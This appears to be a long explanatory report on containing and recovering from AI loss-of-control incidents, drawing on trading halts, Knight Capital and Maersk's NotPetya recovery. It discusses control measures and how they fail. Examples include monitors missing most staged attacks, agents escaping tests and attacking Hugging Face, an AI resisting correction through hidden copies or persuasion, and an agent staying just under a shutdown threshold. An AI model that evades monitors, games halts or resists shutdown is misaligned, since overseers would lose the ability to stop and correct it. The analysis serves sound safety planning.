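The safeguard covered only the futures contracts. FOW reports that a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about the same time, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. In June, the SEC approved a further safeguard that stops trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010).

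The existing market-wide halt had not triggered because it required a fall of 10%. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the market reached the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13% during trading. On three of those four days, shares closed lower than when the halt began. A halt can interrupt selling that is causing more selling, but investors with a good reason to sell will still have it when trading resumes.

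The trading firm Knight Capital had no halt in the part of its trading system that failed. On 1 August 2012, it lost over $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a technician who installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders accidentally activated it. The program no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept trading and made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

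Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second, so an automatic halt at the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind, but only for some of one trading group's strategies.

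The staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to fail in the same way. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). When the SEC (2013) announced the fine, it criticised Knight for mainly checking that its existing controls worked instead of asking which malfunctions they would miss. It also found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents. An AI company would make the same mistake if it closed only the route its agents used last time.

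A badly designed halt can add to a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The market closed early on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January it closed again, less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule starting the next day.

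The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second one stopped trading until the next day. These sales pushed the index towards the second threshold, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. Investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so the halts weren't the only cause of the fall. But the regulator acknowledged a magnet effect when it suspended the rule.

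Expecting a halt does harm when people would lose by being caught in it, because they rush to act first. In Chicago in 2010, nobody needed to rush to avoid a five-second pause. Knight's faulty program could not have anticipated a halt, so a simple limit would have worked well. A capable AI agent might behave more like the Chinese investors. If it works out that 1,000 file transfers an hour will trigger a shutdown, it may stop at 999, or complete its most important transfers first.

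### Accidents and systems that resist

Gruetzemacher uses a similar distinction to decide how to contain an AI that is out of control. If the loss of control is accidental, as when trading systems react to one another too fast, people can end it by breaking the connections between the systems. For these cases, he recommends automatic halts that people can reset once they have found the cause. If the AI is deliberately resisting control, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures. People would authorise each measure and keep it in place until they had verified the threat was gone.

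Each approach has three classes of severity, depending on how much infrastructure people have to restrict or shut down.

| Class | How far the measures go | Accidental failure | AI that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separating national networks | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power |
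| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Several countries shut systems down together | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Once the spread has stopped, people must also remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or it could spread again. In the spread calculation with 20 connections, a single surviving copy would restart the growth about 82% of the time. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions until staff have checked them. Replacing the affected equipment would be the surest method, but he doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage had been close to existential.

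Responders may struggle to tell in the first hour whether a failure is an accident. The attack on Hugging Face looked hostile, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how responders would tell accidental failures from hostile ones. A cautious responder could halt the activity automatically in either case, then treat the system as an opponent until the evidence shows otherwise. This would slow the restart but reduce the harm from a wrong guess.

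Gruetzemacher also counts gradually handing decisions over to AI as an accidental loss of control. An automatic halt is poorly suited to this, because there would be no sudden jump to trigger it. Even if the halt were triggered, an organisation that could no longer work without AI would have to switch the AI back on.

Companies are already building Class 0 measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because it requires a pause when staff are unsure, but 30 minutes may be too long. Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time if its losses had built up evenly. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdowns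 for severe cases.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the attack, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it made this claim. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 staged attacks, in 10 trials. According to Axios, the monitors missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only 8. If every attack was part of every trial, they caught between 23% and 47% of attacks in an average trial. Running the same monitors again would not have helped with the 20 attacks they always missed, and a kill switch can't stop an attack if nothing triggers it.

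An agent may run on many computers at once, so cutting off what it needs can be easier than switching it off. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells a kill switch that blocks the credentials an agent uses. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. If people lost control of the system that renews the licences, the chips would stop by default. Gruetzemacher wants all automatic halts to fail this way. But a worldwide licence system would create another shared point of failure, and an error in it could stop hospitals' computers along with those running a dangerous AI.

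### Emergency plans and last resorts

The more severe classes need governments, which are less prepared. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It describes firewalls and other ordinary security tools as essential but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a system, agree on who alerts whom, and practise regularly.

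These recommendations are less drastic than the measures that might follow if they failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. The pulse could cripple the power supply and communications that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse might also do little to the AI, because buildings shield the equipment inside them, and nobody can know how much would survive without trying it.

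Shutting down the global internet would be less violent but would still disrupt payments, public safety and the control of critical infrastructure. The internet has no central off switch, and many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. A capable AI might also find other connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

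The most targeted option is to release other AI programs, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. These programs would do less direct damage than the other two options, but nobody has built them, and people might lose control of them too. Tight restrictions would make them safer but perhaps too weak to succeed. They might still have an advantage, because people could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative.

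Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance coordination much more important. However, he chose the tools he assessed because the United States could conceivably use them alone and at short notice. He thinks local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably be better than these tools where people can identify the target. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is more hopeful about containment, mainly because he assumes that people will have prepared for it.

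### Halts that are hard to use

Failures can cross borders more easily than orders to stop them. Suppose one country has reduced *R* to 0.8 but its neighbour has not, and ten failures arrive from the neighbour every day. Each leads to five failed systems on average, so the first country loses 50 systems a day until its neighbour acts. It can cut the connection, but it would lose trade and communications with that neighbour. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to negotiate in advance how they would separate their infrastructure and shut systems down at the same time.

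They would also have to agree on what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. Officials who suspect that a rival sent the agents are unlikely to ask that rival to help stop them, and the rival may see a request to shut down its data centres as a trick.

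Some systems may be too useful to switch off. Automatic shutdowns work best for machines that are safe when they stop, such as a lift or a factory robot. A hospital that uses AI to schedule medicines is not safe when the AI stops, unless nurses can take over immediately. After a few false alarms, its managers might raise the threshold for a shutdown or disable automatic shutdowns altogether. They would have less reason to if they could stop one part of the system at a time. MuleSoft's kill switch, for example, can stop a single request or agent without shutting down a company's whole account.

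Even a halt that works perfectly may not be enough. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. But the fuel still needed cooling, and some of it melted after the tsunami knocked out most of the backup power. Similarly, people who depend on a data centre for food, medicine and money still need them while it is off.

In the worst case, containment does as much harm as the failure. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He suggests setting the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that its measures would do. If a shutdown would cost $200 billion, people would order it once the failure had done about that much damage. This is too late if the damage doubles every hour, because the next hour would add another $200 billion. It would be better to compare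 the cost of the shutdown with the damage still to come, but that requires a forecast, which might be wrong.

Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that people may be unlikely to reach it quickly. If leaders knew that hospitals had enough power and shops had enough food for a month, they could act on weaker evidence, and so sooner.

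## What could be recovered afterwards?

Once a failure has stopped spreading, people have to repair the damage it caused, and often the damage from their own emergency measures. Whether they succeed depends on what they have left to rebuild with and whether the cause is gone. The table roughly sorts the four kinds of transition.

| Transition | What people would still have | What could block recovery | Prospects |
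|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of failures | Buildings, staff and most equipment | Lost data, and services that need one another to restart | Usually possible, though perhaps very costly |
| AI that resists correction | Whatever it has not taken over or damaged | The AI itself, including hidden copies | From costly to impossible |
| Decisions gradually handed to AI | Wealth and working infrastructure | Lost skills, and institutions that no longer need people | Possible while people can still do the work and insist on doing it |
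| Intelligence explosion | Probably everything, at first | A company, state or AI system with a lead nobody can close | Depends on who controls the resulting systems |

People could survive in the cases where Gruetzemacher calls regaining control "impossible." They might live in a dystopia, or simply have no influence over their future, and he expects any such outcome to last indefinitely.

### Can engineers make an impossible recovery possible?

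Gruetzemacher hopes to turn cases where recovery is "impossible" into ones where it is "extremely costly" by hardening infrastructure beforehand. He wants experts to list every scenario from which people could not regain control, then find measures that would make recovery possible in each. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment that people control. The check would be in the hardware, where software can't override it. Large power stations could keep a manual shutdown, and restarting them could require two people on site.

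These measures are meant to close the routes to takeover that are certain to work, so that a hostile AI has to rely on ones that might fail. How much this helps depends on how many attempts the AI gets. In a hypothetical example, the AI has ten routes, each with an independent 30% chance of working. If it can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Closing five routes lowers this only to 83%, and closing nine lowers it to 30%, so the measures achieve little until almost every route is closed.

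But if a failed attempt would expose the AI and people would then stop it, the AI would have only one attempt and would choose its best route. If one of the ten routes were certain to succeed, closing it would cut the AI's chance of success from 100% to 30%. Hardening therefore works much better alongside good monitoring and a quick response, neither of which was reliable in 2026.

The list of scenarios is a weak point, because nobody can know that it is complete. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the dangerous route is the one only a more capable mind would think of. Gruetzemacher also assumes that systems that are secure today would withstand a superintelligent attacker. Even if a code is mathematically unbreakable, an AI could persuade or bribe the person who holds the key. He accepts that persuasion would remain a risk, and suggests regulating equipment that people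 might use on an AI's behalf, such as machines for engineering viruses.

Hardening also has to be widespread. A country gains little from safe robots if factories across the border build robots without the check.

The claim is most convincing when people can physically control a machine's power supply or its permission to operate, and least convincing for routes that work through human minds or that nobody has thought of.

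Gruetzemacher adds that hardening might deter a hostile AI by making a takeover harder to plan. But he thinks an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

### A cause that can come back

An AI that resists correction could return from a hidden copy and use what it learned from its first attempt. This makes recovery different from recovery after an earthquake or an epidemic. An earthquake ends by itself, and its aftershocks aren't directed at repaired bridges. A virus can persist and evolve, but not by using knowledge of the health ministry's plans.

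Removing the AI might take months, so Gruetzemacher considers restoring some services while it remains contained. People could turn the power back on but keep computer networks, including consumers' devices, disconnected. If they had cut only the power, they would disable the networks before restoring it. Water pumps and hospital wards could then work again, though without online orders or shared records.

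Keeping the networks disconnected for long would be hard. A hidden AI would have good reason to stay quiet, and each week without signs of one would make reconnecting them more tempting.

After an accidental cascade, there is no opponent to remove, but the weakness that allowed it may remain. If engineers restart the same trading systems with the same connections, the next error can spread the same way.

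### How Maersk rebuilt its network

In 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk recovered from NotPetya, malware that had spread through its network by itself. The attackers had distributed it by taking over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that is standard among firms doing business in Ukraine. On 27 June, NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. That was too fast for people to coordinate a response, so recovery was almost all they could still do.

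After the NotPetya attack, Maersk took ten days to install 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later told the World Economic Forum. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* puts the cost at $250 million or more. CIO Dive reports that Snabe said such a rebuild would normally take at least six months, and that business volume fell by only 20% while the company had practically no computers. If the fall was the same throughout the ten days, Maersk lost the equivalent of two normal days' business. Its staff had switched to manual work to keep the cargo moving.

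Microsoft broke the malware's encryption, but only for one device at a time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). This was too slow for Maersk, which had tens of thousands of devices, so reinstalling everything was more practical.

Maersk also had to keep the malware from reinfecting the rebuilt computers. Deloitte, a consultancy that helped Maersk, says in its *UK Impact Report* that it worked out how to do this within hours of arriving. A joint team then checked more than 1,200 new servers in ten days. Deloitte is describing its own work, but the precaution was clearly necessary. Removing a hostile AI before restoring the systems it could use would be a similar precaution on a larger scale.

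The recovery also depended on luck. Maersk's network needed a directory of its users and what each could access. Companies keep such directories on several servers, called domain controllers, which constantly copy changes to one another. This protects the directory if one server breaks, but not if malware can reach them all. According to Business Knowledge's newsletter *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown*, one uninfected controller remained, in Ghana, and it helped Maersk restore its staff's access. A power cut had reportedly disconnected it before the attack.

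Relying on such luck is risky. Suppose a company has 100 connected copies of its directory, and each is independently offline 1% of the time. The chance that at least one survives a sudden attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Deliberately keeping a single copy offline is much safer if the company can restore it 95% of the time. Two such copies with independent faults would raise the chance of recovery to 99.75%.

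Maersk also had advantages that might be missing after an AI catastrophe. The malware did not change its behaviour when people began to repair the damage. Electricity and telephones worked, and Maersk could get help from Microsoft and Deloitte. But experts were in demand because NotPetya's attackers had targeted about 7,000 companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that when a Maersk executive phoned Microsoft's chief executive, he learned that he was not the first to make such a call that day. If most companies in the world needed to rebuild at once, few would get such help, and rebuilding might take longer than six months.

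### What a planned recovery needs

Maersk's experience suggests that an organisation needs offline backups that predate the intrusion. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 took more than two months to come to light. An office that deletes its backups after 60 days would have no correct copy left if an agent secretly changed its records and nobody noticed for 70 days. Staff also need clean software and a few trusted computers, because they can't safely restore a good backup onto an infected machine.

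People have to keep working in the meantime. Maersk's employees could do this because they knew how to move cargo without computers. Regular days without AI would preserve some of these skills in an office that relies on it, and printed instructions would help with tasks people rarely do by hand.

Spare supplies matter because restoring one service often depends on another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because problems on roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Two services can also depend on each other, as when engineers restarting a power grid may need telephones to coordinate, while the telephone network needs electricity. Batteries and stored fuel let one of them start first.

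Someone also needs the authority to decide what to restore first. Maersk's surviving directory recorded who was allowed to do what on its computers. A government needs something similar, such as a list of who takes over if ministers can't be reached. If an AI can imitate a minister's voice, officials need another way to check orders, perhaps by meeting in person or using codes agreed in advance. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments' existing plans for keeping themselves running would work in a nationwide crisis.

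He also argues that a recovery should be judged on more than its speed. If a government restored all the infrastructure but used the emergency to concentrate power, people might be unable to change course later. A law that grants emergency powers should therefore specify when those powers end and who can end them sooner.

### When much of the economy is gone

A worldwide loss of electricity or digital networks would be far worse than anything Maersk faced. Gruetzemacher draws here on research into how civilisations might recover from collapse. He cites Pilditch and colleagues (2024) for the view that a faster recovery lowers the risk to humanity's survival, and Haydn Belfield (2023) for the view that the quality of the recovery matters, including whether knowledge survives and people restore democratic government.

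A slow recovery could make the loss permanent, because a weakened society may not survive a second disaster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year it has a 2% chance of being destroyed by a war or epidemic. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, if recovery takes ten years, and about 64% if it takes fifty.

Food would be one of the most urgent problems. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce studied in 2015 how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe, and Denkenberger later co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to continue this research. Some of it deals with disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter, in which people might have to eat more seaweed and mushrooms. If industry fails, crops would still get sunlight, but farmers may lack fuel, fertiliser and working pumps. Gruetzemacher says that Jehn and colleagues (2025) modelled how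 shocks such as a worldwide loss of infrastructure through cyberattacks would affect the food supply, and found the food supply fragile. He also says no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

A food reserve gives farmers time to adapt. It lasts for

time = reserve / (monthly consumption − monthly production)

A hypothetical country consumes 100 units of food a month and has 240 units in reserve. If it loses electricity and its farms deliver only 60 units a month, the reserve lasts six months. If the government rations food to 80 units a month, the shortfall halves from 40 to 20 and the reserve lasts a year, which in many places is long enough for another harvest. Rationing works only if officials can still move the food and people trust them to share it fairly.

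Most of this research is about disasters after which nothing opposes rebuilding. The table shows how well some common measures would work if a hostile AI survived.

| Measure | After a disaster without an opponent | If a hostile AI survives |
|---|---|---|
| Food stored locally | Gives people time until the next harvest | Works about as well, if the AI can't control or destroy the stores |
| Farming and repairs by hand | Replace some of the lost machinery | Work about as well, because they need no network |
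| Restoring long-distance trade | Brings in what a region can't make | Needs communications that the AI could use or falsify |
| Rebuilding factories and data centres | Raises living standards again | May give the AI the means to return |
| Refuges in remote places | Help some people survive | Help less if the AI searches for survivors |

Research on simple local measures applies best, and research on the later stages of recovery, when people reconnect regions and rebuild complex industry, applies least. A society could therefore survive for years on stored food and manual work without being able to rebuild a modern economy safely. After an accidental cascade, however, almost all of the research would apply.

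### Adapting before the harm spreads

People can make recovery easier by changing laws, habits and infrastructure before a dangerous ability becomes widespread. They made similar changes for cars, though mostly after the harm had begun. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars did not get slower, but manufacturers added seatbelts and airbags, and governments enforced speed limits.

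*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. It divides these into avoidance, which makes harmful use less likely; defence, which keeps harmful use from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage if it succeeds.

One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a society that relies more and more on AI decision-makers. To avoid the danger, a government could ban automated decisions in critical roles until developers have shown the systems are trustworthy, much as it requires trials for new medicines. To defend against it, the government could require human oversight of certain decisions. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI from a role such as company executive, as competition authorities already intervene against harmful business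 decisions. These measures are illustrations, and Bernardi and colleagues don't claim they would work. The remedy looks the most doubtful, because the agency would need staff who could still recognise a bad decision and run the company without the AI.

Adaptation matters more as falling costs weaken the limits on AI models. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

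But adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some AI risks could cause permanent damage if they go unchecked even briefly. Mass unemployment, for example, could destabilise a society so badly that the resulting problem would be much harder to solve than the original job losses.

The time available depends partly on how long access to the most advanced abilities stays limited. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people know what a leading model can do and ends when others can get a model that does the same. During the buffer, governments could, for instance, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies improve their computer security. They can lengthen it by delaying wide access for a while,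 or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner prefers this to restricting access indefinitely, which she thinks would become more invasive and less effective as costs fell.

The lag between closed models and "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, roughly measures the buffer. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. If a government learned of a dangerous ability on the day a closed model appeared, the ordinary institutions in the time budget would need 120 days to verify, decide and act, which is almost all of the four months. Replacing old computers in hospitals and waterworks would take much longer.

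The lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, put it at six to seven months for computer security. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. A comparison with private tests in *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that they do so by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's average, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

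For some attacks, defenders may have much less time than these averages. Software developers may publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and attackers can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders then have only the time between the fix being published and the update reaching users, however far the model is behind the leading ones.

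The buffer is meant for the misuse of AI by people. It gives no protection against the leading model itself, which may escape before anyone else has a copy. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. She is also pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, even if people use every buffer well.

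### How well anyone can measure resilience

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country's preparedness using figures on its vulnerability (such as its dependence on digital services), its ability to cope with a shock (such as emergency services and medical stockpiles), and its longer-term ability to adapt (such as how many security specialists it is training).

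A trial assessment of Australia's preparedness, based on public data, identified possible improvements, including larger stockpiles for health emergencies. But it didn't produce an overall score, and it couldn't determine whether Australia was prepared enough, because nobody has defined what "enough" would be. Many of the figures came from international rankings, and a country can rank near the top but still be badly prepared if the others are worse. The trial covered cyberattacks and biological or chemical attacks, but not loss of control of AI.

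*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to companies that provide AI agents to others. Such a company makes society more vulnerable as more customers depend on its product, but it can also give them tools to notice a failure and help them recover from it. The paper tests its indicators on Microsoft's public documents. Public documents can show what help a company offers, but not whether a customer could keep working if the agents suddenly stopped.

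Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most measures work against dangers from AI.

Funding for AI resilience is small compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support. Companies have little reason to fund this work themselves, because most of the benefit would go to others.

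A restoration exercise would provide firmer evidence than an index. A hospital could rebuild its patient records on spare computers from an offline copy and time the work. If this took nine days and the nurses could manage on paper for only three, the managers would know they had a six-day gap to close. To prepare for an AI that resists, they could have a second team hide an intruder in the backup and see whether staff find it before reconnecting the network.

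## Is it worth preparing before the danger has shown its form?

Emergency plans, spare equipment and trained inspectors cost money long before anyone knows whether they fit the danger that arrives. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that modern societies spend too much guarding against predicted harms and too little on the ability to cope with surprises. He made this case most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about risks such as nuclear accidents and new medicines. Critics of AI regulation now make the same argument.

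### Anticipation and resilience

Anticipation, in Wildavsky's sense, means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage. A government does this when it forbids a new medicine until the maker has shown it is safe. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky's book, repeats his example of a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for a new disease.

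Resilience here has a wider meaning than in the three-layer scheme, because it includes stopping a failure from spreading as well as surviving it. Resilience can also require preparation. For example, someone has to make an offline backup beforehand, but the backup helps whether a fire, a burglar or an AI agent has destroyed the original.

The better strategy depends on what people know. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less prediction but more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and organisations that can act. The table applies their requirements for anticipation to some dangers from AI and software.

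| Danger | What harm to expect | How likely it is | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update crashes many computers | Clear from past cases | Roughly known | Releasing updates in stages |
| An AI agent escapes from a test | Clear from the incidents of 2026 | Very roughly known | Isolation, though agents have found ways around it |
| An AI resists correction | Known only in outline | Experts disagree widely | Nobody has a proven method |
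| People gradually hand decisions to AI | Known only in outline | Unknown | Rules that keep people in charge might help, but competition works against them |

People can most easily anticipate faulty updates and escaped agents, but they would probably survive those even without anticipating them. Waiting to learn from experience could be fatal with an AI that resists correction or a gradual loss of control, which are the hardest dangers to anticipate.

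### Wildavsky's case, and his exceptions

Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) defended learning from mistakes in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*. He argued that if a society allows nothing new until someone can guarantee it is harmless, it stops making the small errors it would learn from. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people use the early ones and find their faults.

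Wildavsky added that people can imagine endless dangers, though few occur. Ruling them out one at a time is so expensive that small companies may have to give up. A few large organisations then do all the work and respond to danger in the same way, so a threat they have overlooked could hit everyone at once. This is a reasonable worry about AI rules. If only three companies could afford to comply, most of the world would depend on three families of models.

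He also argued that "richer is safer", because wealth helps people survive dangers that nobody foresaw. He compared two earthquakes of similar strength. The one in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while the one in Managua, Nicaragua, in 1972 killed thousands. But this example also supports anticipation, since Los Angeles was safer partly because it had spent some of its wealth on a danger people had predicted. California had tightened its building rules after an earthquake in 1933, and most of the people who died in 1971 were in a veterans' hospital built before then.

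In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond, and he proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already described a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". But Wildavsky and Weiner also warned that a society could use up its resources on evils that might never happen.

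### "Normal technology"

*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the US think tank AEI, applies the book to SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had vetoed. AEI objects that the bill relied on a government committee to choose the right safety measures, when people can find them only as AI progresses. AEI wants parts of the system to keep taking risks so that the whole can adapt, and therefore considers open-source AI essential.

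In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades and to remain a tool that people can control. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks, and argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They also distrust estimates of the probability of disaster, because nobody has anything like the accident records that insurers use. They therefore want governments to aim to reduce the uncertainty, for example by funding better monitoring and research on harms.

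Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* lists four groups of resilience measures: those that protect democratic institutions, those that build the skills defenders need, those that help whatever happens with AI, and those that help only if AI remains under human control. The last group would fail in the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, so the choice between groups matters.

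Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution, but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) they write that restrictions based on expected harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already occurred. They consider precautionary restrictions even harder to justify if resilience could deal with the same risk.

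AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that AI will spread slowly and stay controllable. It also rejects the view that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the LessWrong forum, rejects the same premise but accepts much of the policy based on it, arguing that unusually powerful AI makes it more important not to slow down a country's defences.

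### When nobody gets a second attempt

Trial and error works only if someone can try again after an error. Suppose each trial of a new technology earns a society $10 billion, but one in a hundred also causes $500 billion of damage. After a hundred trials, the society is $500 billion ahead on average and has learned from any accidents. If an accident ends all trials, the chance of completing a hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls such failures "one-way doors" and includes runaway automation among them.

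Even harm that is reversible in principle can become hard to undo if people wait. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example of Collingridge's dilemma. Health experts in the United States warned against it in the 1920s, when only a few companies would have lost a new product by giving it up. Fifty years later, there was far more evidence of harm, but refineries and millions of car engines relied on lead. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road cars until 1996. AI could be harder to give up, because an AI system might itself resist the change.

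Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. An office that introduces AI, for example, can return to its paper procedures only if it keeps them and some of the staff who know them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early is also dangerous, because policies can become entrenched as well as technologies. Suppose a government limits the number of operations in a training run before it knows much about the risk. Companies redesign their models to stay below the limit, and an agency hires hundreds of people to enforce it. Ten years later, better algorithms have made the limit useless, but the companies and the agency have both adapted to it.

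How long a government can wait for evidence depends on how long its preparations take. If it needs five years to build an inspection agency, and the danger becomes clear two years before the point of no return, it has to start at least three years before anyone can be sure what to inspect. It could spend those three years on what any inspection would require, such as training staff and negotiating access to data centres. The detailed rules could wait until the danger was clearer.

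### How to divide the money

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend substantial investment in prevention, response and resilience. Their reasoning is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose prevention fails 10% of the time, response 20% and resilience 50%, and that these failures are independent. The probability that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

Halving any one of these failure rates halves the total to 0.5%, so cutting the failure rate of prevention from 10% to 5% is worth as much as cutting that of resilience from 50% to 25%.

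This changes if one cause can defeat several layers. Suppose that in 30% of the cases in which prevention fails, the same cause also defeats both response and resilience. In the other 70%, these two fail independently at the old rates. The total is then

0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.037, or 3.7%

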